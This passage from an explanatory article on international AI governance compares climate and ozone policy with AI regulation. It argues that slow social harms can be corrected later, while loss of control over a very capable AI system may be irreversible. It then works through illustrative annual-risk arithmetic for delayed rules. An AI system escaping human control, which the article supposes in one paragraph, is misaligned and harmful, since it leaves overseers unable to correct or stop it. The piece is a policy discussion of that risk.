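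They may not have long to use it, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December and his successor may have other priorities. The UK plans to put AI near the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly a process can move when every state has to agree. They began in 2014, and shortly before Bridgetown, governments extended them to 2028.

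### Slow harm and sudden harm

Climate policy can recover from a weak start because the damage builds up gradually. A state that pledges too little in 2025 can pledge more in 2030, and every tenth of a degree of warming it helps avoid still reduces the harm. Some of the harm from delay is permanent, such as extinct species and perhaps melted ice sheets. The ozone treaty also began with limits that were too weak, and its members tightened them before the worst damage occurred.

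The same approach is possible for slow social harms from AI, such as discrimination by algorithms, because regulators can strengthen a weak rule and compensate some of the victims.

Loss of control over a very capable AI system, or the release of dangerous model weights, may be irreversible. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 2% a year until strong rules take effect. If the rules take two years, as after SARS, the total risk in the meantime is about 4%. If they take 25 years, roughly the time from Hiroshima to the NPT, it is about 40%. Nobody knows the true annual figure, and it would probably change as AI improved, but delay raises the chance of total failure instead of steadily adding damage.

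A modest first step can still be worth taking. If record-keeping, outside evaluation and incident reports halved the annual risk from 2% to 1%, they would reduce the total risk over five years of negotiation from almost 10% to about 5%. But they would have to start at once, and they would do more harm than good if governments treated them as a reason to delay the strong rules for another six years.
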